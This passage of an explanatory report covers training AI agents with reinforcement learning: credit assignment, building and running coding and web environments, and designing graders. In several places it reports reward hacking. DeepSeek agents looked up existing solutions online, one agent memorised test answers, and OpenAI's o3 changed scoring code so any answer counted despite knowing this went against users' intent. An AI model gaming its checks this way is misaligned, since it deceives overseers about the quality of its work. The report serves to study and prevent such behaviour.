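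The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer multi-step questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Training with Self-Credit gave 40.6% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Some of the gain comes from the summaries, which let the agents work for 38 or 39 turns on average instead of 11 to 13. A baseline with summaries but uniform credit scored 32.1% and 36.9%. The finer credit therefore seems to add 8 to 10 percentage points, or seven or eight of the 83 test questions.

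Badly directed credit can be worse than uniform credit. Without the larger penalty for repeated failures, the smaller model searched excessively, often failed to commit to an answer, and scored only 26.5%. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently, which is wrong when neither of two clues helps alone but together they determine the answer.

Yin and colleagues also tested GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 26.1% with the smaller model, slightly worse than GRPO, and 38.2% with the larger one, better than GRPO. On GAIA, a set of real-world research questions, it scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO. Its large gains in simulated kitchens evidently don't carry over to every kind of task.

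### Most of the evidence comes from short tasks

ALFWorld and WebShop are where most of these methods have been compared. These are success rates with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | none |
| PPO | 80.4% | 68.7% | a trained critic |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | grouping of recurring states |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | one scoring pass per attempt |
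| SCALE | 97.4% | 83.8% | a critic with two predictions |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% | a few sums per turn |

The table isn't enough to tell which method is best, because papers often copy their baselines from earlier papers and the baselines vary. Most papers report a GRPO score of 77.6% on ALFWorld with this model, but *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.3% and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6%. That difference of about six points is as large as many gaps between rival methods. GiGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is more convincing, since it is still 11 points with the higher baseline.

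Zhang examined 42 of these papers in full and found that only 10 included evidence from repeated training runs. Zhang chose not to rank the methods because the papers differ in their models, data, graders and numbers of attempts.

The tasks are also short. An ALFWorld attempt can last at most 50 turns, and agents trained with SCALE averaged 19. WebShop attempts stop at 15 or 30 turns, and trained agents typically need 6 to 8. Fixing a bug in a code repository often takes several times as many turns, and the longest tasks that companies now care about take hours. Agents averaged the most turns in these experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, with just under 40 for Self-Credit and up to 63 for a rival method. Success rates on ALFWorld are now so close to 100% that the benchmark can hardly show further improvement.

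Finer credit should be more valuable on longer tasks, because GRPO's noise grows with length. But longer tasks also make critics less accurate and recurring states rarer, so the benefit could be larger or smaller at several hundred turns than at 20.

### Why it helps to save and restore an environment

All of these methods have to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang gives two results on when this can be determined from data.

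If an environment can be restored to its exact state before an action, a trainer can run the original action in one copy and an alternative in another, then let the same model finish both under the same grader. The average difference in reward over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to that alternative. The effect also depends on the model, since a stronger model might recover from a mistake that ruins a weaker one's attempt.

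The second result is that text logs alone may not reveal even whether an action helps or harms. Suppose a website shows one of two layouts at random. The agent sees the layout in a screenshot, but the log keeps only text. The agent always clicks the left button on layout A and the right button on layout B, and it always succeeds. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The left button works on both layouts and the right button only on B. Always clicking left would succeed every time, and always clicking right half the time.
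- The right button works on both layouts and the left button only on A. Always clicking right would succeed every time, and always clicking left half the time.

Both produce exactly the same log, so no amount of logged data can show which button is better.

This is a worst case. Logs are enough if they record everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and if the agent sometimes makes each possible choice in the same situation. Agents' logs often don't meet these conditions. For example, they contain the answer to a database query but not the rest of the database.

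An environment that a trainer can save and restore partway through a task is therefore more useful for training than one that only runs from the start. It also saves turns, since eight continuations from turn 90 of a 100-turn task take 80 turns, while eight new attempts take 800.

Even so, if one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, it takes about 50 continuations of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Running that many on every turn would take too much compute, so it makes sense to concentrate on a few important decisions. Results from a method called CARL suggest that this might lose little performance. CARL updates the model only on the actions about which the model was most uncertain, and in its developers' tests it matched full training with 72% fewer updates.

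Restoring an environment requires undoing effects such as database changes and program crashes, as well as giving the model the same conversation again. A container that holds a code repository is fairly easy to copy, but a live website or an outside payment service may be impossible to restore. Even with a good copy, results can vary because of timing or random numbers, so Zhang recommends first running identical copies to measure that variation.

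### Hand-made rewards for progress

A builder can also write intermediate rewards by hand. For the date bug, the builder might add 0.25 whenever one of four failing tests starts to pass. But an agent could then make a test pass, break it and make it pass again, collecting the bonus each time.

Potential-based shaping removes this loophole. The builder chooses a function Φ that measures how promising a state is, such as the share of the four tests that pass, and adds this reward to each step:

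F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, fixing a test earns 0.25 and breaking it loses 0.25, so repeatedly fixing and breaking the same test earns nothing. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state). If Φ is 0 once the task has ended, every attempt from the same start gets the same total bonus, −Φ(starting state). The bonus therefore cannot change which policy is best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999.

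For the same reason, this kind of shaping has no effect on plain GRPO. With γ = 1, every attempt in the group gets the same total bonus, and subtracting the group average removes it. Shaping helps only when the algorithm assigns credit step by step, where Φ serves as a critic's prediction. If Φ were the true chance of success, the shaped rewards would equal the credits an ideal critic would assign.

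Other shaping can change what the model learns to do. In Self-Guide, a method from Wang and colleagues, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A favourable assessment adds 0.1 to the reward and an unfavourable one subtracts 0.1. Ten favourable assessments add as much reward as completing the task, so a model could learn to assess itself favourably without completing the task. To limit this, the researchers start with no reward for the assessments, phase it in between updates 40 and 50, and phase it out between updates 70 and 80.

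Success on ALFWorld rose from 83.6% with GRPO to 95.3%. Most of the gain came from having the agent write the assessments before acting, since success reached 92.2% even when the assessments weren't rewarded.

Huo and colleagues take their signals from the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You pick up" counts in its favour. The signals only scale the reward an action would have received anyway, so an agent can't turn a failed attempt into a rewarded one by picking up objects it doesn't need. Someone still has to write the list of phrases for each environment, and an action can change something without bringing the agent closer to finishing the task.

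### What large companies seem to use

The few detailed public accounts of large training runs point towards simple outcome rewards. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning using GRPO with rewards based on final answers. Its researchers also tried a process reward model but reported it as unsuccessful, because steps were hard to define and check and the model learned to exploit the scores. R1's training was for single-turn reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about agents. Yin and colleagues also describe sparse rewards as typical for training agents, because denser feedback takes a lot of work to define and collect.

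Critics have been used at scale. According to Zhang, ChatGPT and Claude were both trained on human preferences with PPO, which uses a critic, although the responses in that training were short. Researchers at Meta, Tencent and Huawei have tested finer credit assignment for agents on small open models, but they don't say whether their companies use the methods in products. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their agent training for outsiders to know whether they use such methods.

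Simple rewards are practical for a company with thousands of different environments because a final score works in all of them, while the finer methods may need recurring states, restorable environments or an accurate critic. Running more attempts can also reduce the noise. Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on more attempts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, but conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as tasks get longer.

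## What does it take to build and run a realistic software or web environment?

A final reward is a reliable training signal only if the environment works. If a test fails at random or a button does nothing, a correct attempt can score 0, and no credit assignment method can fix that. Two examples, a coding task made from a real repository and a copy of a booking website, show how much work and checking an environment needs.

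### Turning a repository into a task

The builder starts with an existing code change. For the date bug, this is the pull request (a proposed set of edits) that the library's maintainers accepted to fix it. The pull request includes a description of the problem, a working solution and usually some tests. The task begins from the commit, or saved version of the code, just before the fix. Most pull requests are unsuitable, often because the description is vague or there are no tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, or less than 5%.

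Next, the builder has to make the old code run. It may need package versions that have since disappeared, or a compiler that isn't listed in any of its files. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent opens the old commit in a basic Linux container, tries to run the existing tests, and installs whatever is missing until they work. The successful commands become a recipe for rebuilding the container. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the container has internet access only while the agent builds it. The tests run offline, so the agent has to install everything they need in advance.

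The original bug report often makes a poor instruction. It may rely on a screenshot or give away the fix, or the tests may check for behavior that isn't in the report. Suppose the real fix raises an error for times that occur twice when the clocks go back, and the tests check for that error. An agent that returns the earlier of the two times has made a reasonable choice, but it scores 0. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that releases open models, Reflection looks for such cases by having an agent write a different solution that fits the instruction and run the tests on it.

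The builder runs the tests on the old code and again with the fix applied to find out which must start passing and which must keep passing. Some tests fail at random, for example because they depend on timing. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) keeps a task only if three repeated runs agree, while *BeyondSWE* requires five. Repeated runs catch very unreliable tests but miss many that fail less often. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, and if it is kept, a tenth of correct attempts will score 0.

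The builder also has to keep the agent from looking up the answer. A repository's history includes later commits, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model can cheat by opening them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that DeepSeek's agents searched online for existing solutions by installing newer releases of packages and downloading GitHub code through package mirrors. For the date bug, the current version of the library would contain the fix. Builders therefore delete the later history and limit which sites the container can reach.

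Finally, the builder confirms that the reference fix passes and an empty submission fails under the same conditions as in training. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, ran this check at Amazon on the 500 reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified. They found that 15 fixes got different results under different conditions, including 11 when the container had no internet access. For two tasks, an empty submission passed. People had already checked all 500 tasks by hand, so builders evidently still need to run each task in the setting the agent will use.

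### Copying a web application

Suppose a builder wants to train agents on a site like Airbnb. One task is to move a guest's booking to the following weekend if it costs at most $50 more, and to tell the host.

The builder first makes the interface. Agents see the page as a screenshot or as structured text and respond by clicking and typing. Kourabi and Patel describe tools that put an application in a container with a small server on top. The server turns a command such as "click at this point" into an action in the application and returns the result.

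The pages need a database behind them, with rules for changing it. Moving the booking should free the old nights, block the new ones and recalculate the price. A crude copy might change only the date on the screen.

The builder then fills the database with listings, guests, prices and past bookings that are consistent with one another. The data should include plausible wrong choices, such as another guest with a similar name. If the site had only three listings, an agent could succeed without learning to search. The site also needs accounts with different permissions, since a guest can ask to move a booking but shouldn't be able to change the host's prices.

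Each attempt gets its own copy of the starting database. Otherwise, the first of eight attempts might book the last free room and leave the other seven with a different task. To reset the site, the builder restores the saved copy and clears anything outside the database, such as uploaded files and open login sessions.

At the end, the grader checks the database, not the agent's account of what it did. The booking should have the new dates, the host should have a new message, and unrelated records should be unchanged. For some tool-use tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes comparing the final state with an expected hash, a short code computed from the data. Even a tiny difference normally produces a different hash, so the builder has to leave details such as the time of the booking out of the hashed data. The agent could also word the message to the host in many acceptable ways,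 so the message needs a separate rule or a model to judge it.

According to Barber and Denain, one such application might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly holds just one.

### Why companies use copies instead of live sites

On the real site, eight attempts at the booking task could make eight real changes, each affecting a guest and a host. The trainer couldn't undo them reliably, and prices might change between attempts, so a difference in reward might have nothing to do with the agent's choices. Thousands of agents could also overload the site.

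Many website owners don't want agents on their sites. Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool, according to Barber and Denain. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. A company can reuse these copies for later models.

A copy is useful only if it behaves enough like the original. One researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that there were many useless environments because "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means having an AI write software with little checking. Bugs can make a correct attempt fail, or teach the agent habits that don't work on the real site. For example, if the copy accepts bookings for nights that are already taken, an agent can learn to book without checking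 availability.

This is one person's judgement, and the interviews don't measure how common bad copies are. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection had a similar experience with terminal tasks and rejected the open-source ones it examined because their quality was too low.

A realistic environment should include some faults, because real tools fail. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes deliberately adding imperfections to make agents more robust. A search tool that sometimes times out can teach an agent to retry, as long as the task can still be completed.

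### What realism demands

Persistent state becomes hard to maintain as an environment grows. Meituan's environments cover more than 20 subject areas, each with over 60 tools that act on shared databases. A refund tool, for instance, needs payment records that match the bookings and guests. If one record is missing, a valid request can fail, and a correct attempt then scores 0. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes preventing this by adding a tool only once everything it depends on is in place.

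The people an agent talks to are hard to simulate because their replies should depend on what the agent asks. Of Reflection's tool-use tasks, 59% involve several messages from a simulated user, with about 13 turns and 30 tool calls on average. The user is played by either a script, which can't handle unexpected questions, or a language model, which might give a hint in one attempt but not in another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes checking that the simulated user cannot reveal the answer.

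Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine Slack messaging with a browser and a code editor, so that a request to change a feature can arrive while the agent is working, as it might from a real colleague. Each extra application adds data that must be kept consistent with the others. If a client moves a meeting, the calendar, the message thread and the project plan may all need to reflect it. The number of pairs of applications that could be inconsistent grows from three with three applications to 45 with ten.

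Delays test whether an agent remembers what it was waiting for. If a supplier replies the next morning, the agent should do other work and then return to the order. Simulating that delay requires a clock that every application shares. Logins also complicate the environment, because sessions expire and some sites send a code to a phone. Keeping the agent permanently logged in is simpler, but then it never learns to handle these problems. An environment that includes logins must also simulate the phone or mailbox, since giving thousands of experimental agents real passwords would be unsafe.

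Long-run consequences are probably the hardest to reproduce. In software, a builder can follow one request with another that builds on it, so that a careless design makes the second job harder. But in other domains, the builder may not know what the consequence should be. If an agent raises a shop's prices, for example, the builder has to choose a rule for how many customers leave over the next six months. The agent will learn that rule even if real customers behave differently.

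### Finding tasks of the right difficulty

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, while one suggested also including some tasks at 0%. A task the model never passes is useful only if it is possible. One way to check this is a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the reference solution. This takes as much expert time as the task itself.

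It takes less work to discard every task that a strong model fails repeatedly, as Reflection did for terminal tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible. The filter therefore also removes valid tasks that are just too hard for current models, and long tasks are especially likely to be among them.

A task can also seem hard because its environment is faulty. The container may have too little memory, or the agent may be unable to reach a website it needs. Reflection used language models to examine groups of attempts that all failed and decide whether the task was hard, unclear or broken.

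As the model improves, companies replace easy tasks. Meituan measures pass rates before training, starts with easier tasks and gives more attempts to the tasks the current model should learn most from. Reflection removed software tasks that a reference model solved reliably, and introduced a harder set 83% of the way through its main training run. The model's success rate on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 35% shortly before the change to 41% at the end of the run. The harder tasks may have helped, but Reflection also added web-search tasks at about that point, and the model had more training.

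### Running thousands of copies

A training run needs many environments at once. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes up to 32,000 running on about 400 machines. Huang and colleagues report that the largest jobs at DeepSeek also request up to 32,000 sandboxes, the isolated containers and virtual machines in which agents act. One cluster of about 160 machines, shared by many jobs, creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and has had over 380,000 running at once.

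Sandboxes can be packed this densely because they are mostly idle. In Amazon's sampled coding runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to produce its next action, according to Yan and colleagues. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Memory is harder to share because the agent's files and running programs have to remain available between commands.

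Starting thousands of sandboxes at once strains the network and disks. In one test, Amazon's system took 308 seconds to deliver 10,000 of them. In DeepSeek's samples, attempts read only 4–13% of the data in each container image, the package of files from which a container starts. DeepSeek therefore loads files when a program first needs them. In a test with 8,192 containers, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes this way, compared with over an hour when machines downloaded complete images first. *SWE-MiniSandbox* makes setup much faster by avoiding containers, but copying and resetting the repository and its Python installation take nearly half of the remaining setup time.

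The safest reset is to throw the sandbox away and start another. Reusing one is quicker but riskier, because the usual Git commands for restoring the code can leave behind installed packages, altered settings and background programs. When Amazon reuses a container for grading, its system compares these things with a record made at the start and deletes the container if it can't restore them. It also retires each container after eight uses.

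When other work interrupts training, DeepSeek can pause a small virtual machine by saving its memory and the state of its running programs, then resume it later. A trainer could also use the saved state to compare two actions from the same point in a task, if the system can make several copies of it.

### Slow attempts and stale data

Some attempts take much longer than others. In Reflection's agent training, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took over an hour. At that rate, a batch of 128 attempts has a 92% chance of including at least one that long. About one in five updates included an attempt that had taken more than six hours. If the trainer waited for every attempt, most of its processors would be idle most of the time.

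Adding processors to run the attempts helps only partly. *PEARL* (2026) reports that in one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, attempts took 81.8% of training time even with four times as many processors as the updates had. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that the agent's work takes up most of an attempt's time. Setup and grading take little time on average but are occasionally very slow.

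Most large systems now train asynchronously, updating the model as soon as enough attempts have finished while others continue. Meituan's system is two to four times as fast as one that waits for every attempt, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*.

The drawback is stale data. If an attempt starts with version 100 of the model and reaches the trainer at version 110, the model is trained on choices it might no longer make. Training algorithms can correct for this by comparing how probable each action was under the old and new versions, but the correction becomes less reliable as the versions diverge. In Reflection's run, tokens were on average five versions behind the trainer.

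Deciding when to start new attempts is tricky. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two methods that failed. Starting a whole new batch after each update made training measurements swing sharply. Starting a new task only after every attempt in a GRPO group had finished caused delays, because one slow attempt could hold up the group.

Asynchronous training can also favour short tasks. Short attempts finish first, so the earliest updates would contain few long ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several batches of attempts before the first update to avoid this. Discarding stale attempts creates a similar bias later, because harder problems often take longer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore separates the staleness an attempt acquires while running from what it acquires while waiting for the trainer. Its method counts all of the waiting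 time, but counts the running time according to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

Reflection lets an unfinished attempt continue after the model changes, so one attempt may combine actions from several versions of the model. It discards attempts that pass a deadline and keeps a group only if enough of its attempts finish. This limits delays, but too short a deadline would remove the slow successes needed for training on long tasks.

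An interrupted attempt can sometimes be resumed or restarted. DeepSeek used to run the program that controls the agent alongside training, so interrupting the training job stopped that program too. The program now runs separately, so training can reconnect to it and continue. Reflection restarts an attempt from the original instruction if a machine running the model fails. If a container crashes, the trainer shouldn't treat the result as the agent's failure. Solar Open 2's training system filters out such attempts.

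### When the history no longer fits

The history of a long attempt can exceed the model's context window, the number of tokens it can read at once, even though the environment still holds all its files. When the history reaches 80,000 tokens, Meituan's system has the model summarise earlier tool results, then replaces those results with the summary. If the attempt reaches its maximum number of turns, the system discards the history and starts again from the original question.

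With this combination, accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, rose from 55.8% to as much as 73.1% as agents received more computing time. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* also found that 15,000 training examples of good summaries improved accuracy by about 3%. Both results measure question answering, so they don't show how much summarising improves what the model learns during reinforcement learning.

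Summaries can omit details that matter later. An agent that writes its plan to a file can reread it, but only if it remembers that the file exists. An environment for long tasks therefore has to preserve both the application and the agent's working notes.

### Does a month-long task take a month to simulate?

Usually not, because a month of human work includes time that an agent or a simulation can skip. Suppose a person needs 30 days to move a company's billing to new software. These numbers are invented:

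| Part of the month | Person | Agent in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, deciding and writing | 110 hours | 17 hours, for 3 million tokens at 50 per second |
| Running tests and copying data | 60 hours | 60 hours on the same machines |
| Nights, weekends and waiting for replies | 550 hours | A few seconds, if the clock can jump ahead |
| Total | 720 hours | About 77 hours |

The agent finishes in just over three days. Most of that is the 60 hours of machine time, which would be the same whoever gave the command. Using a tenth of the data would cut the machine time to six hours and the total to about 23, but the builder could miss problems that appear only at full size. Machine time seems to be a smaller share of current coding tasks, since Amazon's sandboxes were idle most of the time, waiting for the model.

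To skip waits, an environment must be able to advance its own clock. If a supplier will reply on Thursday and the agent has nothing else to do, the environment can move directly to Thursday and deliver the message. Calendars, deadlines and login sessions must all follow the same clock. When a task depends on a real process, such as growing cells or observing actual customers, the environment can skip the delay only by inventing a result, which may be wrong.

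Training would still be slow at three days per attempt. If each of 200 updates had to wait for a new set of 77-hour attempts, training would take about 21 months. Asynchronous training would avoid most of the waiting, but with an update every hour, one attempt could span 77 versions of the model. A trainer could instead start some attempts from a saved point near the end of the task, though those attempts wouldn't teach the model to make the earlier decisions.

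A blind solve could still take a person the full month, because people can't work at the simulation's speed. But experts can check different tasks at the same time, so a company doesn't have to wait a month for each one.

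## How do you write a reward that a capable model cannot cheat?

No one knows how to write a reward for open-ended work that a capable model cannot cheat. Builders instead combine several imperfect graders and fix them as models find ways to exploit them. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, and one founder of an environment company said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that builders will always have to keep fixing rewards, because no fixed reward stays effective as the model trained on it improves.

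### Four ways to grade a financial report

Suppose an agent has to prepare a company's quarterly financial report. It must take sales from the billing system, costs from the accounting ledger and salaries from the personnel system, and reconcile figures that disagree. Then it has to explain the main changes since last quarter and email the report to the finance director. A builder could grade the attempt in four ways:

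| Grader | What it can check | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Revenue matches the known total, and the balance sheet balances | Whether the explanation of a fall in profit makes sense | Time to write the tests, then almost nothing per attempt |
| Check of the final state | The director received the report, and the ledger is unchanged | Anything the builder didn't think to compare | A simulated company with consistent records, then almost nothing per attempt |
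| Rubric applied by a judging model | The report explains the fall in profit and mentions a large legal payment | False statements that sound right, and faults the rubric leaves out | Expert time for each rubric, plus at least one model call per attempt |
| Real-world outcome | The director uses the report without correcting it | Errors that nobody notices | Long waits, and real harm from bad attempts |

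Tests precisely check whatever they cover, but an agent could pass by typing in the expected revenue without calculating it from the billing data. A careful builder would change a few invoices and check that the revenue total changes too. Tests also measure little of a program's quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same tests even though some are much better designed.

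Checks of the final state need similar care. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on companies that sell training data, a record that an email was sent isn't enough to show that the agent did the task correctly, because it may have picked the wrong recipient or left out the attachment.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. The judging model marks which criteria the report meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. If explaining the fall in profit has a weight of 5, mentioning the legal payment 3, and avoiding unsupported forecasts 2, a report that omits only the legal payment scores 7/10. Real rubrics are much longer. Huxiu reports that some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria and a few have over 100.

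Real-world outcomes are closest to what the company wants, but they are slow and noisy. If the reward were next quarter's profit, it would depend mostly on things other than the report. GRPO would also require trying each of eight attempts at the report in that same quarter, which is impossible because the quarter happens only once.

Users' reactions arrive sooner. *The Verification Horizon* describes training on 125,528 sessions in which Alibaba's engineers worked with a coding assistant. A language model labelled the engineers' replies. After the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. Training the model towards work that users approved and away from work they rejected raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for imitating the same sessions without the labels. The model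 learned from a fixed record, so this doesn't show what would happen if a model could keep adjusting to please live users. Users can also approve flawed work, as when a finance director misses an error on page 30 of a report.

A builder can combine graders by multiplying their scores. When a task in *Multi-step SWE* is to make a library faster, the reward is c × v, where c is 1 if the library still gives correct outputs, v is 1 if it beats a set speed, and each is otherwise 0. For the financial report, the reward could be the test result times the state check times the rubric score. Good prose then can't make up for a wrong total, as it could if the builder added the scores. But multiplying produces more zeros, which makes a sparse reward even sparser.

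### Correct work marked wrong

A grader can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, although experts had checked all 500 of its problems by hand. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description, which made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person:

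- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 are faulty.

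OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention, which it had learned from the software's release notes. When a test is too strict, the attempts that pass tend to be those where the model guessed or recalled the required detail. Training on such a problem would reinforce guessing and penalize sound solutions.

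OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that faults like these were much more common in tasks a model never solved than in tasks it usually solved. Qwen's researchers had an agent inspect each task and removed those with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two coding benchmarks and left a third about the same.

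### Why long tasks are harder to grade

Longer tasks usually have more correct solutions. There may be only a few sensible ways to fix the date bug, but two good financial reports can group costs differently, choose different charts and emphasise different causes. A test written around one report may reject the other.

Long tasks also leave more room for side effects. Over 200 turns, an agent with access to three company systems could change records in any of them, for example by editing the ledger to make two figures agree. A builder can catch such changes by comparing the whole database before and after, but only if they know which changes are legitimate. In *Multi-step SWE*, most graders re-test what the agent built in earlier steps, so the agent generally can't pass a new step by breaking old work.

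The goal itself is harder to write down. The finance director may not realise that refunds should be listed separately until seeing a report that combines them with sales. *The Verification Horizon* makes the same point about software, where people often can't state all their expectations until they see one violated.

Long tasks also offer more loopholes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used the same features together. For example, the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests combined them.

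Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

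Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes honest failures, such as features that an agent built in good faith but couldn't get to work together. Program length explains only about a fifth of the variation. The gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate success on large programs than that agents cheat more on large programs.

A low pass rate makes grading errors more damaging. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of good attempts and wrongly accepts 2% of bad ones:

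| Attempts that are really good | Attempts that earn the reward | Share of rewarded attempts that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 52% |

The same grader can lead training to reinforce mostly good work on an easy task but mostly bad work on a hard one, because more of the attempts at the hard task are bad. Long tasks tend to have low pass rates, so they need a grader that almost never accepts a bad attempt.

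### When a rubric helps, and when it teaches a model to please the judge

Rubrics make it possible to train on work that no test can fully check. Qwen's researchers used one for web pages, where the code can run without errors and still produce an ugly or confusing page. Their judging system clicks through the page in a browser, and a model scores a recording of this against a checklist. When they used the system to select a model's best attempts and trained the model on them, its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Judges that looked only at code and screenshots worked less well, because the model learned to get higher scores by writing longer code.

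*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, examined how much the choice of judge matters. The researchers trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in each run. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

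With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after the scores given by three frontier models had levelled off. On medical questions, the share of criteria newly marked as met by this judge that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

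A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with the better judge, frontier models using the rubrics preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same frontier models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A model trained this way to write financial reports might list every imaginable risk.

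With the better judge, the model kept improving on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. But HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to whether an answer includes certain content, so its scores may have the same bias. These experiments all used single answers, so they don't measure how rubrics affect long tasks with tools.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation:

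judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

A judge that grades 92% of criteria correctly, as GPT-OSS-120B did on average, will make about four mistakes on a 50-item rubric. Random mistakes largely average out over many attempts, but training reinforces whatever the judge consistently favors, such as longer reports.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same criteria. It scores all attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The method raised the scores a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

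### How often frontier models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts at a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was over 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every attempt at one of them. The model could read the scoring code on the research tasks, which may explain some of the difference. It sometimes cheated by finding the answer the scoring program had already calculated, or by changing the program so that any answer counted as correct. METR's methods probably missed some cases.

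The model often seemed to know that cheating wasn't what the user wanted. On one task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat barely helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results from 20 attempts with each instruction. The model planned to cheat in 80% of attempts with the original instruction, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

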